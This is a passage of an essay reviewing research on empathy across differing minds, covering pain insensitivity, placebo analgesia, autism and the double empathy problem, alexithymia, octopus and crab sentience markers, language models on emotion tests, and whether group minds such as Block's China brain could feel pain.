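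Saxe finds errors in mindreading that simulation would not predict. In one experiment, a child and an adult watched someone move a bead into a bag from a dish of red and green beads. A second dish held only yellow beads. The child knew the bead was green, but the adult did not. When asked what colour the adult thought it was, children of about four overwhelmingly said red, and none said yellow. A child who simulated the adult should have answered that the adult didn't know or, if her own knowledge leaked in, that the adult thought it was green. The children seemed instead to be applying a false rule that ignorant people get things wrong.

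Adults also have false rules about other minds. Kruger and Gilovich asked husbands and wives how often they were responsible for good and bad events in their marriage. The spouses took about as much responsibility for the bad events as for the good ones, yet each predicted that the other would claim more of the good. If they had used their own minds as models, they should have expected their partners to be as even-handed as they were.

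Simulation theorists have answers to some of these objections. For example, young children may lack the processing capacity to run the simulation properly. Saxe accepts that simulation explains the curse of knowledge, and she favours a mixed account in which people need a theory to set up a simulation and adjust it. Her contrast between the two kinds of error also assumes that the model slide is the right shape. If the model curves differently from the real slide, its errors will also all go one way. So when two minds have different architectures, we can no longer use a steady bias to tell whether the observer is simulating.

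Her best evidence is about beliefs, and she allows that people may understand some basic emotions through something more like resonance. Pain could well be closer to those emotions than to beliefs.

### People who have never felt pain

People with congenital insensitivity to pain, a rare condition, offer a direct test of whether understanding pain requires simulating it with one's own. If it does, they should be bad at judging other people's pain. Nicolas Danziger and his colleagues compared such patients with other people in *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006). The researchers described painful situations in words and asked how much each would hurt, and the patients' answers did not differ from the comparison group's. The patients were also about as likely as the others to see pain in facial expressions.

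When the groups watched video clips of injuries in which the victim showed no visible or audible sign of pain, the patients rated the pain significantly lower than the comparison group did. Their ratings also varied more from one patient to another, and they had weaker emotional reactions. Patients who scored higher on emotional empathy rated others' pain higher, but the researchers found no such link in the comparison group.

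These results fit well with the idea that the patients modelled other people's pain from outside. They had learned from other people which events hurt, and they could read a grimace. When an injury was shown without a grimace, most people could draw on their own experience of pain, which the patients lacked. But the patients did not fail completely, and some evidently compensated, perhaps because the more empathetic ones had spent more of their lives paying attention to what hurts other people.

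However, the patients are very different from a mind that has never felt bad. They know fear and grief, and they grew up among people who talked about pain and tried to teach them to avoid it. In terms of the hot-pan example, they had plenty of other bad feelings to combine with what people told them. The study shows that someone can understand a good deal about pain without having felt it, but it doesn't show that a Vulcan could do the same.

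In 2009, Danziger and his colleagues scanned patients' brains while they looked at pictures of body parts in painful situations and of faces in pain. According to ShockMD's *The Neurobiology of Empathy through Pain Research* (2009), the researchers expected less activity than usual in the anterior insula and anterior mid-cingulate cortex, two regions that researchers associate with automatic resonance to others' pain. They also expected the patients to rely on regions along the brain's midline that are active in emotional perspective-taking.

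The first prediction failed because both regions responded to others' pain in the patients as well as in the comparison group, according to Newton (2013) in *Walking a fine line*. The second did better because the midline regions were more active in more empathetic patients. According to the British Psychological Society, the researchers suggested that the patients were using perspective-taking to make up for being unable to simulate what pain feels like in the body. Commenting on the study in Science News' *I feel your pain, even though I can’t feel mine*, pain researcher Marco Loggia wondered whether the same regions let humans empathise with a dog that has hurt its tail.

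### What shared brain activity can show

The failed prediction is puzzling only if activity in the insula and cingulate cortex means that someone is reliving pain. Many researchers had thought so because the same regions respond when people are hurt and when they see others hurt. Gerrans describes a well-known experiment in which Tania Singer and her colleagues scanned women while the women or their partners received mild electric shocks. The anterior insula and part of the cingulate cortex were active in both cases. Regions that process where and how the body is hurt responded only to the women's own shocks. *The empathic brain and its dysfunction in psychiatric populations* reports that other researchers found single neurons in patients' cingulate cortex that responded both to painful heat and to the sight of someone else receiving it.

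This is what one would expect if people simulate the badness of another's pain but not its location. But there are other explanations, because a brain region can be active during both one's own pain and another's without doing the same thing each time. The insula and cingulate cortex respond to many striking events, and an injury is striking whoever has it. A single point in a brain scan also averages over a very large number of neurons, so two groups of neurons with different functions can look like one.

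Krishnan and colleagues (2016) tried to get around the averaging by comparing detailed patterns of activity rather than just which regions were active. They found different patterns for felt and observed pain, and the pattern for observed pain seemed more related to perspective-taking than to bodily feeling. Braboszcz, Brandao-Farinelli and Vuilleumier (2017), in *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others*, object that the instructions may have produced this result, because participants had to imagine the injury happening to themselves or judge whether someone was suffering, which invites perspective-taking. In their own experiment, people only had to press a button when they saw a left hand, and the patterns for felt and observed pain overlapped in the insula. That comparison used just 11 people, too few to settle the matter. Both results may be right if people take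 in another's pain differently depending on what they are trying to do.

Two further findings make it risky to infer pain from activity in these regions. *Hard to ignore*, by Cocks, quotes a study in which researchers applied normally painful pressure to two people who cannot feel pain. In both, the "pain matrix", the set of regions that usually responds to pain, reacted normally. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage*, by Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues (2015), describes a patient who was still emotionally aware of pain after extensive damage to the insula, anterior cingulate and amygdala. If these regions are an unreliable guide to pain in humans, overlap would be an even worse guide to a mind with no insula.

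### Dulling one's own pain

A better test is to reduce people's own pain and see whether their response to other people's pain changes too. If it does, feeling pain and responding to another person's pain probably share more than a location in the brain. A laboratory in Vienna has done this with fake painkillers. Hartmann, Riva and colleagues (2021) summarise the earlier experiments and add their own in *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others’ Pain*.

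In a 2015 study by Rütgen and colleagues, one group took a placebo painkiller and another took nothing. The placebo group felt less pain themselves. They also gave lower ratings of empathy and unpleasantness when another person received painful stimulation, and had less activity in the left anterior insula and mid-cingulate cortex. Placebo painkillers work partly through the brain's own opioids, and naltrexone, a drug that blocks opioids, removed the effect on both people's own pain and their empathy. Another research group later found similar ratings with real painkillers.

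This is good evidence that people usually draw on their own capacity for pain when they respond to someone else's pain. It is less clear how specific the effect is to pain. A placebo also dulled people's responses to unpleasant touch, whether they or someone else felt it, and real painkillers reduced empathy with positive emotions. Perhaps painkillers make people a little less responsive to everyone's feelings. But naltrexone reversed the placebo's effects on pain and not on touch, which suggests that at least one mechanism is specific to pain.

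Hartmann and colleagues asked whether the sharing extends to particular parts of the body. After registering their predictions, they rubbed an inactive gel on volunteers' right hands and called it a powerful local anaesthetic. They rubbed a gel on the left hands too, but truthfully described it as inactive. To make the deception convincing, they secretly weakened the shocks to the right hand. They kept 45 of the 78 recruits, and most of those excluded had not responded to the placebo. After subtracting ratings of harmless shocks, the researchers found that these 45 rated painful shocks about 1.6 points lower on the right hand than on the left, on a scale from 0 to 8.

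The volunteers then looked at pictures of everyday accidents to people's left and right hands. They rated injuries to right hands as no less painful than injuries to left hands, though they should have found them less painful if they were simulating with the matching hand. The gap between ratings of painful and harmless pictures was 5.42 points for right hands and 5.38 for left hands, and the unpleasantness ratings were no lower for right hands either. Regions that process bodily sensation responded equally to both hands, and the anterior insula responded more to injured right hands, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

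This does not contradict the earlier result, since the gel may have reduced empathy for both hands equally. To check for this, the researchers compared the volunteers with 38 people who had rated the pictures beforehand without a placebo. The volunteers found the painful pictures less unpleasant to look at (4.08 against 5.05), but rated the pain of the people in them no lower. So they may have shared less of the pain while judging it to be just as bad. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and the two groups rated the pictures under different conditions, so it is only suggestive. If it holds up, it gives some hope that minds unable to share human pain might still be able to judge how bad it is.

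Braboszcz and colleagues used hypnosis instead. They selected people who were easy to hypnotise and suggested to them that their right hand was as numb as a statue's. Under hypnosis, heat had to be about 1.3°C higher on average before the participants called it painful. The participants also looked at photographs of hands, some being cut by a scalpel and some only holding one. In the 17 people with usable data, the amygdala, the anterior insula and other regions responded more strongly to the injured hands than to the uninjured ones in the normal state. Under hypnosis this difference disappeared, although the insula still responded strongly to rare, unexpected pictures.

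The researchers did not ask for ratings during the scan because that might have disturbed the hypnosis. Several participants said afterwards that the injuries had upset them less, but this is anecdotal. The study also had no comparison with upsetting pictures that did not involve pain, so relaxation might explain some of the change. The placebo pill experiments are stronger evidence because they measured people's reported feelings as well as their brain activity.

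Galli, Sebastianelli and colleagues (2025), in *Chronic Pain Modulates Empathic Responses in People with Spinal Cord Injury*, compared 15 people who had chronic pain after a spinal cord injury with 15 uninjured people. The injured group scored lower on an empathy questionnaire (55 against 68), and those whose long-term pain was most unpleasant reported the least concern for others. If people understand others' pain by reusing their own, one might expect the opposite, with those in the most pain being the most empathetic. The study is small, and the injury itself could be responsible for some of the difference, but people in constant pain plausibly have little attention left for other people's pain.

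The drug studies and the studies of people who cannot feel pain are compatible. Most people seem to use their own capacity for pain when they respond to another person's pain, but someone without that capacity can still understand much of it through general knowledge, other feelings and close attention. Nobody has tested a person who has only general knowledge.

### Language models on emotion tests

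Language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, may come closer to that case. They learn about pain mainly from human writing and have no body to injure. Schlegel and colleagues (2025) gave five standard tests of emotional intelligence to six language models, all since superseded. Such tests typically describe a situation and ask what the person in it probably feels, or what would help. The models answered 81 per cent of the questions correctly on average, compared with 56 per cent for the people in the tests' original validation studies.

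These scores show that models can learn a great deal about human feelings from text, but not how they reach their answers. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that a mind could predict people without simulating them, but a high score is equally consistent with something like a simulation inside the model. The scores also don't show whether a model feels anything or cares about the people described. And because the correct answers on such tests come from human theories and judgement, a model that shared our false rules about other minds could avoid losing marks for them.

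The tests also resemble the part of Danziger's study that the patients found easy, which was judging pain from a description. The patients found it harder to judge pain from silent clips of accidents. A closer comparison would be to show a model such clips, ask it how much each accident hurt, and check its answers against those of the people who had been injured.

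## Empathy between people who think differently, and between species

Simulation becomes less reliable as two minds become less alike. So when one person misreads another, the first person may lack an ability that most people have, or both may have the ability but fail because each person's mind is a poor model of the other's. Someone who lacks the ability should misread everybody, including people like himself. If the difference between the two minds causes the misreading, it should happen in both directions and mostly disappear among people who are alike.

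Psychologists have tested these predictions mainly by studying autism. Clinicians diagnose autism partly by lifelong difficulties in social communication, which many researchers have attributed to a deficit in the autistic person's own mindreading.

### The double empathy problem

The sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, rejects this explanation. *On the ontological status of autism* (Milton, 2012) uses the term "double empathy problem" for a breakdown in mutual understanding between people with very different outlooks. The breakdown gets worse the more their outlooks differ. Milton calls it double because both people experience it. He writes that non-autistic people who try to empathise with an autistic person are often badly wrong, and that their attempts can feel invasive, especially when they ignore the autistic person's protests.

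Milton suggests that many autistic people understand non-autistic society better than it understands them, perhaps because they need to to get by. Yancy made the same point about Black Americans' understanding of white Americans. If Milton is right, practice can partly make up for a difference between minds. But he argues from sociology and experience, and reports no experiment.

The best-known experiments on his claim resemble the party game in which players whisper a message along a line. In *Autistic peer-to-peer information transfer is highly effective*, Crompton, Ropar and colleagues (2020) divided 72 adults into nine chains of eight. Three chains were entirely autistic, three entirely non-autistic, and three alternated between the two. A researcher read the first person in each chain a surreal 30-detail story about a bear. That person retold it to the second, who retold it to the third,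 and so on, and the researchers counted how many details each person passed on.

People passed on an average of 13.0 details in autistic chains, 12.4 in non-autistic chains and 8.9 in mixed chains. People in mixed chains also tended to report less rapport. This is what Milton's account predicts, since autistic people communicated with one another as well as non-autistic people did.

However, the gap was widest at the first person, who had heard the story from the researcher, not from anyone in the chain. In every mixed chain this person was non-autistic and knew that the next person was autistic. Crompton and colleagues suggest that these speakers may have been anxious, or may have simplified the story to help. The mixed chains also kept a smaller share of what the first person passed on (52 per cent on average, against 59 in non-autistic chains and 64 in autistic ones), so the first speakers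 can't explain the whole gap. Crompton and colleagues describe the mixed chains as losing details faster, but their own regression doesn't support this. The coefficients imply that mixed chains started five or six details behind and then lost about 1.6 details per person, against about 2.2 in non-autistic chains. With only three chains of each kind, one or two unusual speakers could have caused much of the difference.

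A larger replication, *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people* (Crompton, Foster and colleagues, 2025), did not find the gap. The researchers published their plan in advance and tested 311 adults in Edinburgh, Nottingham and Dallas, in 54 chains of six. Each chain passed on a fictional story and a factual passage, again with 30 details each. Half of the mixed chains began with an autistic person, and about a third of the participants were not told who in their chain was autistic.

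The three kinds of chain did not differ significantly in how many details they passed on. A model that ignored the kind of chain was favoured by a factor of about 8 for the story and 125 for the factual passage. Autistic chains lost details of the story slightly faster than non-autistic ones, but this difference was barely significant and nobody had predicted it, so it may be due to chance.

The results for rapport also only partly fit Milton's account. On a scale from 0 to 500, speakers in non-autistic chains rated their rapport about 36 points higher than speakers in mixed chains did, and about 33 points higher than speakers in autistic chains did, so autistic chains had hardly more rapport than mixed ones. Knowing who was autistic seemed to raise rapport a little, but the effect was significant only for listeners.

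Both studies count against the idea that autistic people are generally poor at passing on information. Only the smaller one suggests that a mismatch makes things worse, and the larger one deserves more weight. Crompton and colleagues offer several explanations. The participants in the replication varied more in age, gender, ethnicity and IQ, which may have hidden the effect of autism. They were also younger, and younger autistic people may do more to hide their autism. Reciting a passage may also be too one-sided to capture the difficulties of a real conversation. These explanations are reasonable, but if age and ethnicity can hide the effect of autism, then autism is one difference among several, perhaps not a very large one.

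The bigger problem is that neither study measured empathy. The researchers deliberately chose passages with no social content, and someone can remember that a bear did something strange without understanding anyone's feelings.

### Misreading autistic people's feelings

Cheang, Skjevling and colleagues (2024), in *Do you feel me?*, come closer to testing empathy. They showed 81 adults from the general population videos of people describing emotional events in their own lives. Some narrators were autistic, but the viewers did not know this. Viewers continuously rated how intense the narrator's emotions were, and the researchers correlated these ratings with the narrator's own.

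Viewers followed the autistic narrators less accurately when the emotion was happiness (an average correlation of 0.78, against 0.87) or sadness (0.86 against 0.91). The difference was not significant for anger or fear. Viewers were equally good at naming the emotions of both groups, and equally likely to say they felt the same emotion. They reported stronger bodily sensations when autistic narrators described anger or fear.

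So the viewers misread autistic people, but only slightly. The study used only two autistic and two non-autistic narrators, so the differences might come from those four individuals rather than from autism. Because it did not recruit people with an autism diagnosis as viewers, it did not test the other half of the claim, that autistic people also misread non-autistic people.

Cheang and colleagues found that viewers with more autistic traits were no better than other viewers at following the autistic narrators, which does not fit easily with the idea that likeness is what matters. They also describe an earlier study in which autistic people were as poor as non-autistic people at recognising autistic facial expressions. Studies of movement fit Milton's account better. According to Crompton and colleagues, autistic and non-autistic people each predict the actions of their own group more accurately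 than those of the other. Likeness may therefore help people read some cues but not others.

Researchers use "double empathy problem" for many things, including memory for a story, rapport, reading faces and predicting movements. Livingston and colleagues argue in *The double empathy problem* (2024) that the idea is poorly defined and that researchers confuse it with other concepts. They warn against using it in clinical practice until this improves. Bollen and van Grunsven reply in *In Defense of the Double Empathy Problem Hypothesis* that the field urgently needs it as an alternative to fallacies and injustices in mainstream autism research. Both could be right, since an idea can correct a one-sided view and still be too vague to test. There is currently better evidence that non-autistic people misread autistic people than that being alike prevents misreading.

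### People who cannot identify their own feelings

Some failures of empathy may still come from alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying and describing one's own feelings and in telling them apart from bodily sensations such as a racing heart. A person with alexithymia might notice a tight stomach before an exam and think it was something she ate. About one person in ten has alexithymia, compared with about half of autistic people, so when a study finds a difference in empathy between autistic people and others, the cause may be alexithymia rather than autism.

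Bird, Silani and colleagues (2010), in *Empathic brain responses in insula are modulated by levels of alexithymia*, tried to separate the effects of autism from those of alexithymia. They chose 18 autistic and 18 non-autistic men so that both groups had a similar range of alexithymia. Each man brought a partner, relative or friend, or was paired with a researcher he had got to know. From inside a brain scanner, he could see his own hand and his companion's, and coloured arrows showed who was about to receive an electric shock and whether it would hurt.

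In both groups, men with more alexithymia had a weaker response in the left anterior insula when their companion was in pain (correlations of about −0.51 and −0.54). After the researchers took alexithymia into account, the responses of autistic and non-autistic men did not differ. The arrows also avoided a problem with many earlier tests, which required participants to read a face. A man who avoids looking at people's eyes may do badly on such tests even if he would feel a good deal once he knew the other person was in pain.

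The men's ratings of how unpleasant they found their companion's shocks did not depend on alexithymia. Bird and colleagues speculate that men with alexithymia may have answered using a simple rule, perhaps based on what seemed socially appropriate. If so, they relied on an outside model, and Danziger's patients, who had never felt pain, seem to have done the same.

The study does not show that autistic people, on average, share other people's pain as much as non-autistic people do. Because alexithymia is more common among autistic people, Bird and colleagues expect that a representative group of them would have a weaker response. The study was also small and included only men, and activity in the insula is an uncertain guide to what anyone feels.

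Later studies have had mixed results:

- Lassalle and colleagues also found that people with more alexithymia had weaker brain responses to others' pain, according to *Relationships between Affect Recognition, Empathy, Alexithymia, and Co-Occurring Conditions in Autism*.
- Santiesteban and colleagues tested whether people come to feel the emotion that they attribute to someone else. *Alexithymia and Autistic Traits as Contributing Factors to Empathy Difficulties* reports that autistic people did so as much as others, once the researchers allowed for alexithymia. They still had some difficulty judging afterwards what the other person had felt.
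- *Trait Autism is a Better Predictor of Empathy than Alexithymia* found that autistic traits predicted affective empathy better than alexithymia did. People with more autistic traits had *more* affective empathy, which fits neither the idea that autism reduces it nor a simple version of Bird's explanation.
- In *Empathic Accuracy and Cognitive and Affective Empathy in Young Adults*, alexithymia did not explain why autistic participants had lower empathy scores on a questionnaire or followed anger less accurately. Those with more alexithymia did report more personal distress.

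Some of this disagreement probably comes from the measures, since questionnaires require people to describe their feelings even when they have trouble doing so. The studies also measure different things. For example, *No association between alexithymia and emotion recognition or theory of mind* found that alexithymia did not account for adolescents' difficulties in recognising emotions, but someone who fails to recognise an emotion can still share it after learning what it is.

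*Impairment of affective and cognitive empathy in high functioning autism* offers another explanation. The researchers gave 34 autistic people and 33 others short descriptions of emotional situations. Participants rated how they would feel in each situation, how a friend or stranger would feel, and how they would feel on imagining that person in it. The autistic group reported weaker reactions of their own, which statistically accounted for their lower scores on both affective and cognitive empathy, as one would expect if they were using their own reactions as a model for other people's. But the researchers scored the answers against typical ones. An autistic participant who correctly predicted that an autistic friend would react mildly could lose marks, so the test cannot easily distinguish a lack of empathy from a difference in what people feel.

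Bird's account of affective sharing is still the more plausible one, at least for pain, but it is far from settled. If it is right, how much a person shares another's pain depends partly on how well they recognize their own feelings, which varies widely among both autistic and non-autistic people.

### Likeness and familiarity between species

All these people have human brains and faces and live among other humans. Differences between species are much larger, and people seem to empathize less with species more distantly related to them. Aurélien Miralles, Michel Raymond and Guillaume Lecointre studied this in *Empathy and compassion toward other species decrease with evolutionary divergence time* (2019). About 3,500 people looked at pairs of photographs of living things, including animals, plants and fungi. Some chose the one whose feelings or emotions they thought they could understand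 better. Others chose which they would save first if both were in danger of death.

Both kinds of choice depended strongly on how long ago the species' ancestors had separated from ours. People chose apes and other mammals more often than fish, and fish more often than insects. Beyond a certain evolutionary distance, empathy stopped falling. The researchers suggest that closer relatives share more visible features with humans, such as faces and limbs, and that these features trigger reactions people normally have to one another.

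The study suggests that likeness matters, but it can't separate likeness from familiarity. Most people have seen more dogs than lampreys, so they have had more chances to learn how dogs act when frightened. The study also measured how well people *thought* they understood each species, and they could be wrong. For example, many people see a grin when a chimpanzee bares its teeth, although it often does so out of fear.

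In *Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience* (2014), Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues put a free rat in an arena with another rat trapped in a narrow tube, which the free rat could open from outside. Rats learned to free their cagemates and strangers of their own strain. Albino rats generally did not free strangers of a black-and-white strain, but after an albino rat had lived with one black-and-white rat, it freed strangers of that strain too.

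The researchers then had black-and-white mothers raise albino pups that never met another albino. As adults, these rats freed black-and-white strangers but not albinos, so their help depended on which strain they knew rather than on genetic resemblance. Knowing just one individual could be enough for a rat to help strangers of the same strain.

The experiment leaves some doubt about why rats open the tube. Alan Silberberg and colleagues argued in 2014 that they may simply want company. This can't be the whole explanation, because in Ben-Ami Bartal's earlier work rats also freed a cagemate when the tube opened into a separate space and the two could not meet. A rat might still be acting from its own distress rather than concern for the other. In another of her experiments, rats on an anti-anxiety drug did not free trapped companions, although they still opened tubes to get chocolate. This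 suggests that rats free others partly because they are distressed themselves.

In 2021 Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues examined the brains of rats that had been tested with a trapped rat of a familiar or unfamiliar strain. A network that included the insula was active in both cases. The nucleus accumbens, a region linked to reward and motivation, was more active with the familiar strain, and its activity correlated with helping. Perhaps the rats detected the distress of a rat from an unfamiliar strain but were not motivated to help it. If so, living with another strain changed their motivation more than their ability to detect suffering.

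Familiarity may not overcome every difference. The two strains belong to one species, and their bodies, calls and fears are almost identical. Even before a rat gets used to the other strain, it has a good model of what being trapped is like for those rats. A human could keep a spider for years and grow fond of it without learning much about whether it feels anything.

### Two ways to be wrong about an octopus

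People can be wrong about animals in two opposite ways. They can read human feelings into an animal that does not have them, which is what "anthropomorphism" usually means. For example, the shape of a dolphin's jaw makes it seem to smile even when it is ill. People can also refuse to recognise feelings that are there, which the primatologist Frans de Waal called "anthropodenial". They can make this second mistake about other humans too. Into the 1980s, surgeons sometimes operated on newborn babies with little or no anaesthesia, partly because many doctors doubted that newborns could feel pain.

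Each error comes from a reasonable habit. Using oneself as a model works well for understanding other people, so people also do it with dolphins. Scientists try not to credit an animal with more than is needed to explain its behaviour, but they can easily go from "we have no need to assume a feeling" to "there is no feeling". Which error is worse is partly a moral question.

Both errors are easy to make about the octopus. Its last common ancestor with humans, probably a small worm-like animal, lived more than 500 million years ago. An octopus has about 500 million neurons, roughly as many as a dog has in its cerebral cortex, and about two-thirds of them are in its arms. An arm can do a great deal without instructions from the brain, and even a severed arm will pull away from something harmful.

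An octopus that wraps an arm around a diver's wrist and stays there may be finding out whether she is food, because octopuses taste with their suckers. If the diver feels that it likes her, she is applying what she knows about humans to the octopus. A human who held someone's wrist this way would probably be expressing affection or fear.

If a crab injures an octopus's arm, the arm jerks back. We can't tell from this whether the octopus feels pain, because a severed arm would react the same way. But the arm's ability to react alone doesn't rule out pain, since signals from the injury may also reach the brain. A person who touches a hot stove pulls back by a reflex in the spinal cord, and the burn still hurts a moment later.

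To find out, researchers need behaviour that an arm could not produce by itself. The biologist Robyn Crook looked for it in *Behavioral and neurophysiological evidence suggests affective pain experience in octopus* (2021). She injected dilute acetic acid into one arm of each octopus and then kept the animal in a chamber it had previously preferred. The octopuses later avoided that chamber, while octopuses injected with harmless salt water did not. When she numbed the injured arm with a local anaesthetic, the octopuses came to prefer the chamber where they had felt the relief, but uninjured octopuses did not. The injured animals also scraped away skin at the injection site with their beaks, and recordings from the nerves connecting the arms to the brain showed prolonged activity that stopped when she applied the anaesthetic.

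The injury must have affected the parts of the octopus that learn and choose, because an arm alone cannot remember a room and decide to stay out of it. The octopus also sought relief from the injury. This is much better evidence of pain than a recoil or the diver's impression. It doesn't prove that the injury felt bad, since an unfelt signal might in principle teach an animal to avoid a place. But a sceptic has to explain why an unfelt signal would do so much of what pain does in humans.

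### Lists of markers and where they fail

Crook's experiment doesn't depend on whether anybody can imagine being an octopus. Jonathan Birch and colleagues applied this approach much more widely in their *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans* (2021), which the British government commissioned. They examined more than 300 studies of octopuses, squid, crabs and their relatives, using eight criteria:

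1. The animal has nociceptors, receptors that respond to harmful stimuli.
2. Parts of its brain bring together information from different senses.
3. Nerve pathways connect the nociceptors to those parts of the brain.
4. Painkillers, anaesthetics or the body's own equivalents change its response to harm.
5. It weighs harm against reward, for example by putting up with more to keep something valuable.
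6. It protects an injury in a flexible way, such as by rubbing or guarding the place.
7. It learns to associate harm with other things, beyond merely getting used to a stimulus or becoming more sensitive to it.
8. When injured, it values a painkiller or anaesthetic.

No single criterion is enough, and the case becomes stronger as an animal meets more of them. The reviewers were highly confident that octopuses meet seven of the eight criteria, and only moderately confident about the remaining one, the fifth. They called this very strong evidence of sentience, which they defined as the capacity to have feelings. They were highly confident that true crabs meet five criteria and called the evidence strong.

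Experiments on hermit crabs show how the fifth criterion works. Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel gave the crabs small electric shocks inside their shells. The crabs were more likely to leave a less preferred kind of shell than a preferred one. A fixed reflex would have driven them out of both kinds equally, so the crabs seem to have weighed the shock against the value of the shell.

A list like this is an outside model of the kind the paramedic used, and it corrects for some of the biases of empathy. Someone who has watched a moving film about an octopus may feel a great deal for octopuses and nothing for crabs, but the same eight criteria apply to both. Two people who disagree about a crab can also identify the criterion they disagree about and design an experiment to test it, which they could hardly do if they were arguing about whether the crab *seems* to suffer.

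Markers can fail in several ways, however, most simply when nobody has looked for them. Birch and colleagues warn that a low score for some groups, such as certain shrimps, may reflect a lack of research. Biologists long doubted that insects tend their wounds, but in 2024 Matilda Gibbons and colleagues reported that when a hot probe touched one of a bumblebee's antennae, the bee groomed that antenna more than the other.

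A test may also suit one species and not another. Naked mole-rats, burrowing rodents from East Africa, hardly react to acid on the skin but respond normally to pinching and heat. A researcher who repeated Crook's experiment on them might find nothing and wrongly conclude that they feel no pain.

A marker can also be present without any feeling. James Grau and colleagues found that after they cut a rat's spinal cord, the part below the cut could still learn to hold a leg in the position that prevented shocks. Few people think that the lower half of a spinal cord suffers. An engineer could also build a simple robot that guards a damaged wheel and weighs damage against battery charge. Birch has since argued that behavioural markers are especially unreliable for language models, which can reproduce human descriptions of pain because they learned from them. The markers are better evidence in an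 octopus, which could not have copied them from us and whose lineage split from ours hundreds of millions of years ago.

The list also covers only suffering related to injury or threat. An octopus could meet all eight criteria, and we would still not know whether it becomes bored or lonely in a tank. Meeting seven criteria instead of five is stronger evidence that an animal can suffer, but it does not mean the animal suffers more intensely.

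The choice of markers still relies on likeness to humans. Researchers chose these eight because they accompany pain in humans and other mammals. That is a sensible place to start, since humans can say what hurts, but a mind with a very different architecture might suffer without nociceptors or wounds to guard. A low score is therefore weaker evidence against suffering in minds less like ours.

Some philosophers have asked whether an octopus's arms might have simple experiences of their own, separate from those of the brain. Birch and colleagues apply their criteria to whole animals, which makes sense if each animal has at most one set of feelings. A severed arm has nociceptors and pulls away from harm, though it meets few of the other criteria. Crook's results are good evidence that an injury to an arm matters to the octopus as a whole, but they cannot show whether the arm itself also feels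 pain.

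## What a collective mind is, and whether its members can still suffer

Unlike an octopus's arms, which belong to one animal, the members of a collective mind might be whole people, each able to act and feel independently. Together they might form a single agent, a single subject of experience, or both. A group agent is an organised group with its own goals, beliefs and decisions, whether or not it feels anything.

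A court can be a group agent. Suppose three judges must decide whether a builder owes damages, which he does only if he had a contract and broke its terms. The first judge thinks he had a contract and broke it. The second thinks he had a contract but kept to it. The third thinks he broke the terms but that they never amounted to a contract. If the court votes on each question separately, it will find, by two to one each time, that he had a contract and that he broke its terms. It will then hold him liable, although two of the three judges think he isn't. But the fact that a court can reach a conclusion most of its members reject doesn't mean that it feels anything.

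### Two kinds of unity

*In Defence of the Hivemind Society* (Danaher and Petersen, 2020) uses two scales to describe how far a group has merged. Rational unity is how far the members share beliefs, desires, intentions and reasoning, so that the group acts as one agent. Phenomenological unity is how far they share experiences, for example by all in some sense seeing or feeling the same thing. Both depend on how much the members share and for how long.

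Danaher and Petersen use "hivemind" in two senses. In the broad sense, individual agents together form a further agent with some moral significance, but each member keeps moral value of its own. In the narrow sense, the members have merged into the whole and no longer have separate value. Danaher and Petersen think the difference between the two is a matter of degree.

A company has some rational unity during working hours but no phenomenological unity. If a crate falls on a warehouse worker's foot, the company may change its rules about stacking crates, but nobody in the accounts department feels the pain. The staff may disagree about a great deal, but a single person's desires also conflict, and Danaher and Petersen conclude that conflict alone doesn't stop a group from being an agent. They are more doubtful that states are agents, because states usually contain too much discord.

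An ant colony probably has more rational unity than a company, although no ant directs it. The entomologist William Morton Wheeler argued in 1911 that a colony behaves as a "unitary whole" and is best seen as an organism. Prospect's *What it's like to be an ant* (2021) describes an experiment based on the Kanizsa triangle, in which three notched discs make people see a triangle that isn't there. Researchers arranged slices of melon the same way, and ants walked in single file along the edges of the missing triangle. The researchers suggested that the swarm might see the illusion even if no single ant does. But ants following one another's scent from slice to slice might walk the same lines without anything seeing a triangle.

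Nobody knows whether an ant colony has any experiences. In 2019, scientists proposed training colonies to forage more or less when the light changed, then giving them an ambiguous signal to see whether they reacted anxiously. The test could be informative, but a colony of separately anxious ants might react the same way as a colony that is itself anxious.

The Borg are a collective in *Star Trek* that absorbs other species by force. The version philosophers usually discuss is near the top of both scales. Danaher and Petersen use a Borg-like society to illustrate the narrow sense of "hivemind".

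Two human brains joined by an artificial link could be almost anywhere on either scale, depending on what passes between them. *Merging Minds* (Lyreskog, Zohny and colleagues, 2023) describes BrainNet, a system that linked three people in 2019. Two of them watched a game like Tetris while a computer read from their brain activity whether they wanted to rotate a falling block. The third, who couldn't see the screen, received their decisions as magnetic pulses to the visual part of her brain and made the final choice. Each partner sent little more than a yes or a no, which they could have said aloud.

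Lyreskog and colleagues distinguish weak links of this kind, in which separate individuals collaborate, from strong links, which would create a new joint entity. The philosopher Paul Churchland has suggested how a strong link might work. The two halves of each human brain communicate through a thick bundle of fibres called the corpus callosum, and he thinks halves of different people's brains could in principle learn to communicate in a similar way. People joined like this might share a pain instead of only sending information about it.

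The narrow sense of "hivemind" combines the loss of agency with the loss of feeling, which need not happen together. A drone that has no goals of its own and can't decide to leave may no longer be an agent, but it might still feel pain. If it does, its pain still matters, just as a newborn baby's pain matters even though the baby has no long-term plans.

### Whether a group can feel anything

The best-known argument against group consciousness comes from *Troubles with Functionalism* (Block, 1978). The paper criticises functionalism, the view that a state is pain because of its causes and effects, whatever it is made of. Block first imagines a human-looking body with a crowd of little men in its head, each with one simple job. For example, when the card on the wall shows the letter G and light 17 comes on, one man presses button 191 and changes the card to M. Together, the men reproduce the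 way a particular person's inputs lead to actions and further inner states.

Block then replaces the little men with the roughly one billion people of China, who communicate by radio, read the letters displayed on satellites, and control an artificial body for an hour. If functionalism is true and the person they are copying would be in pain, the nation is in pain too, whatever its citizens feel. Block thinks we have at least an initial reason to doubt that the nation feels anything.

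He admits that this intuition is weak evidence, since a lump of grey tissue doesn't seem likely to have feelings either. But we know that brains can have feelings because we have both ourselves, and we have no such knowledge about nations. The artificial body's screams wouldn't be good evidence of pain either, because its makers designed it to copy someone who screams.

Schwitzgebel (2014), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, argues for the opposite conclusion. By materialism he means that people are conscious because of how the matter in them is organised. His argument is roughly this:

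1. Rabbits are conscious, so consciousness doesn't require great intelligence.
2. Aliens that behaved much like us would be conscious even if their insides were very different from ours.
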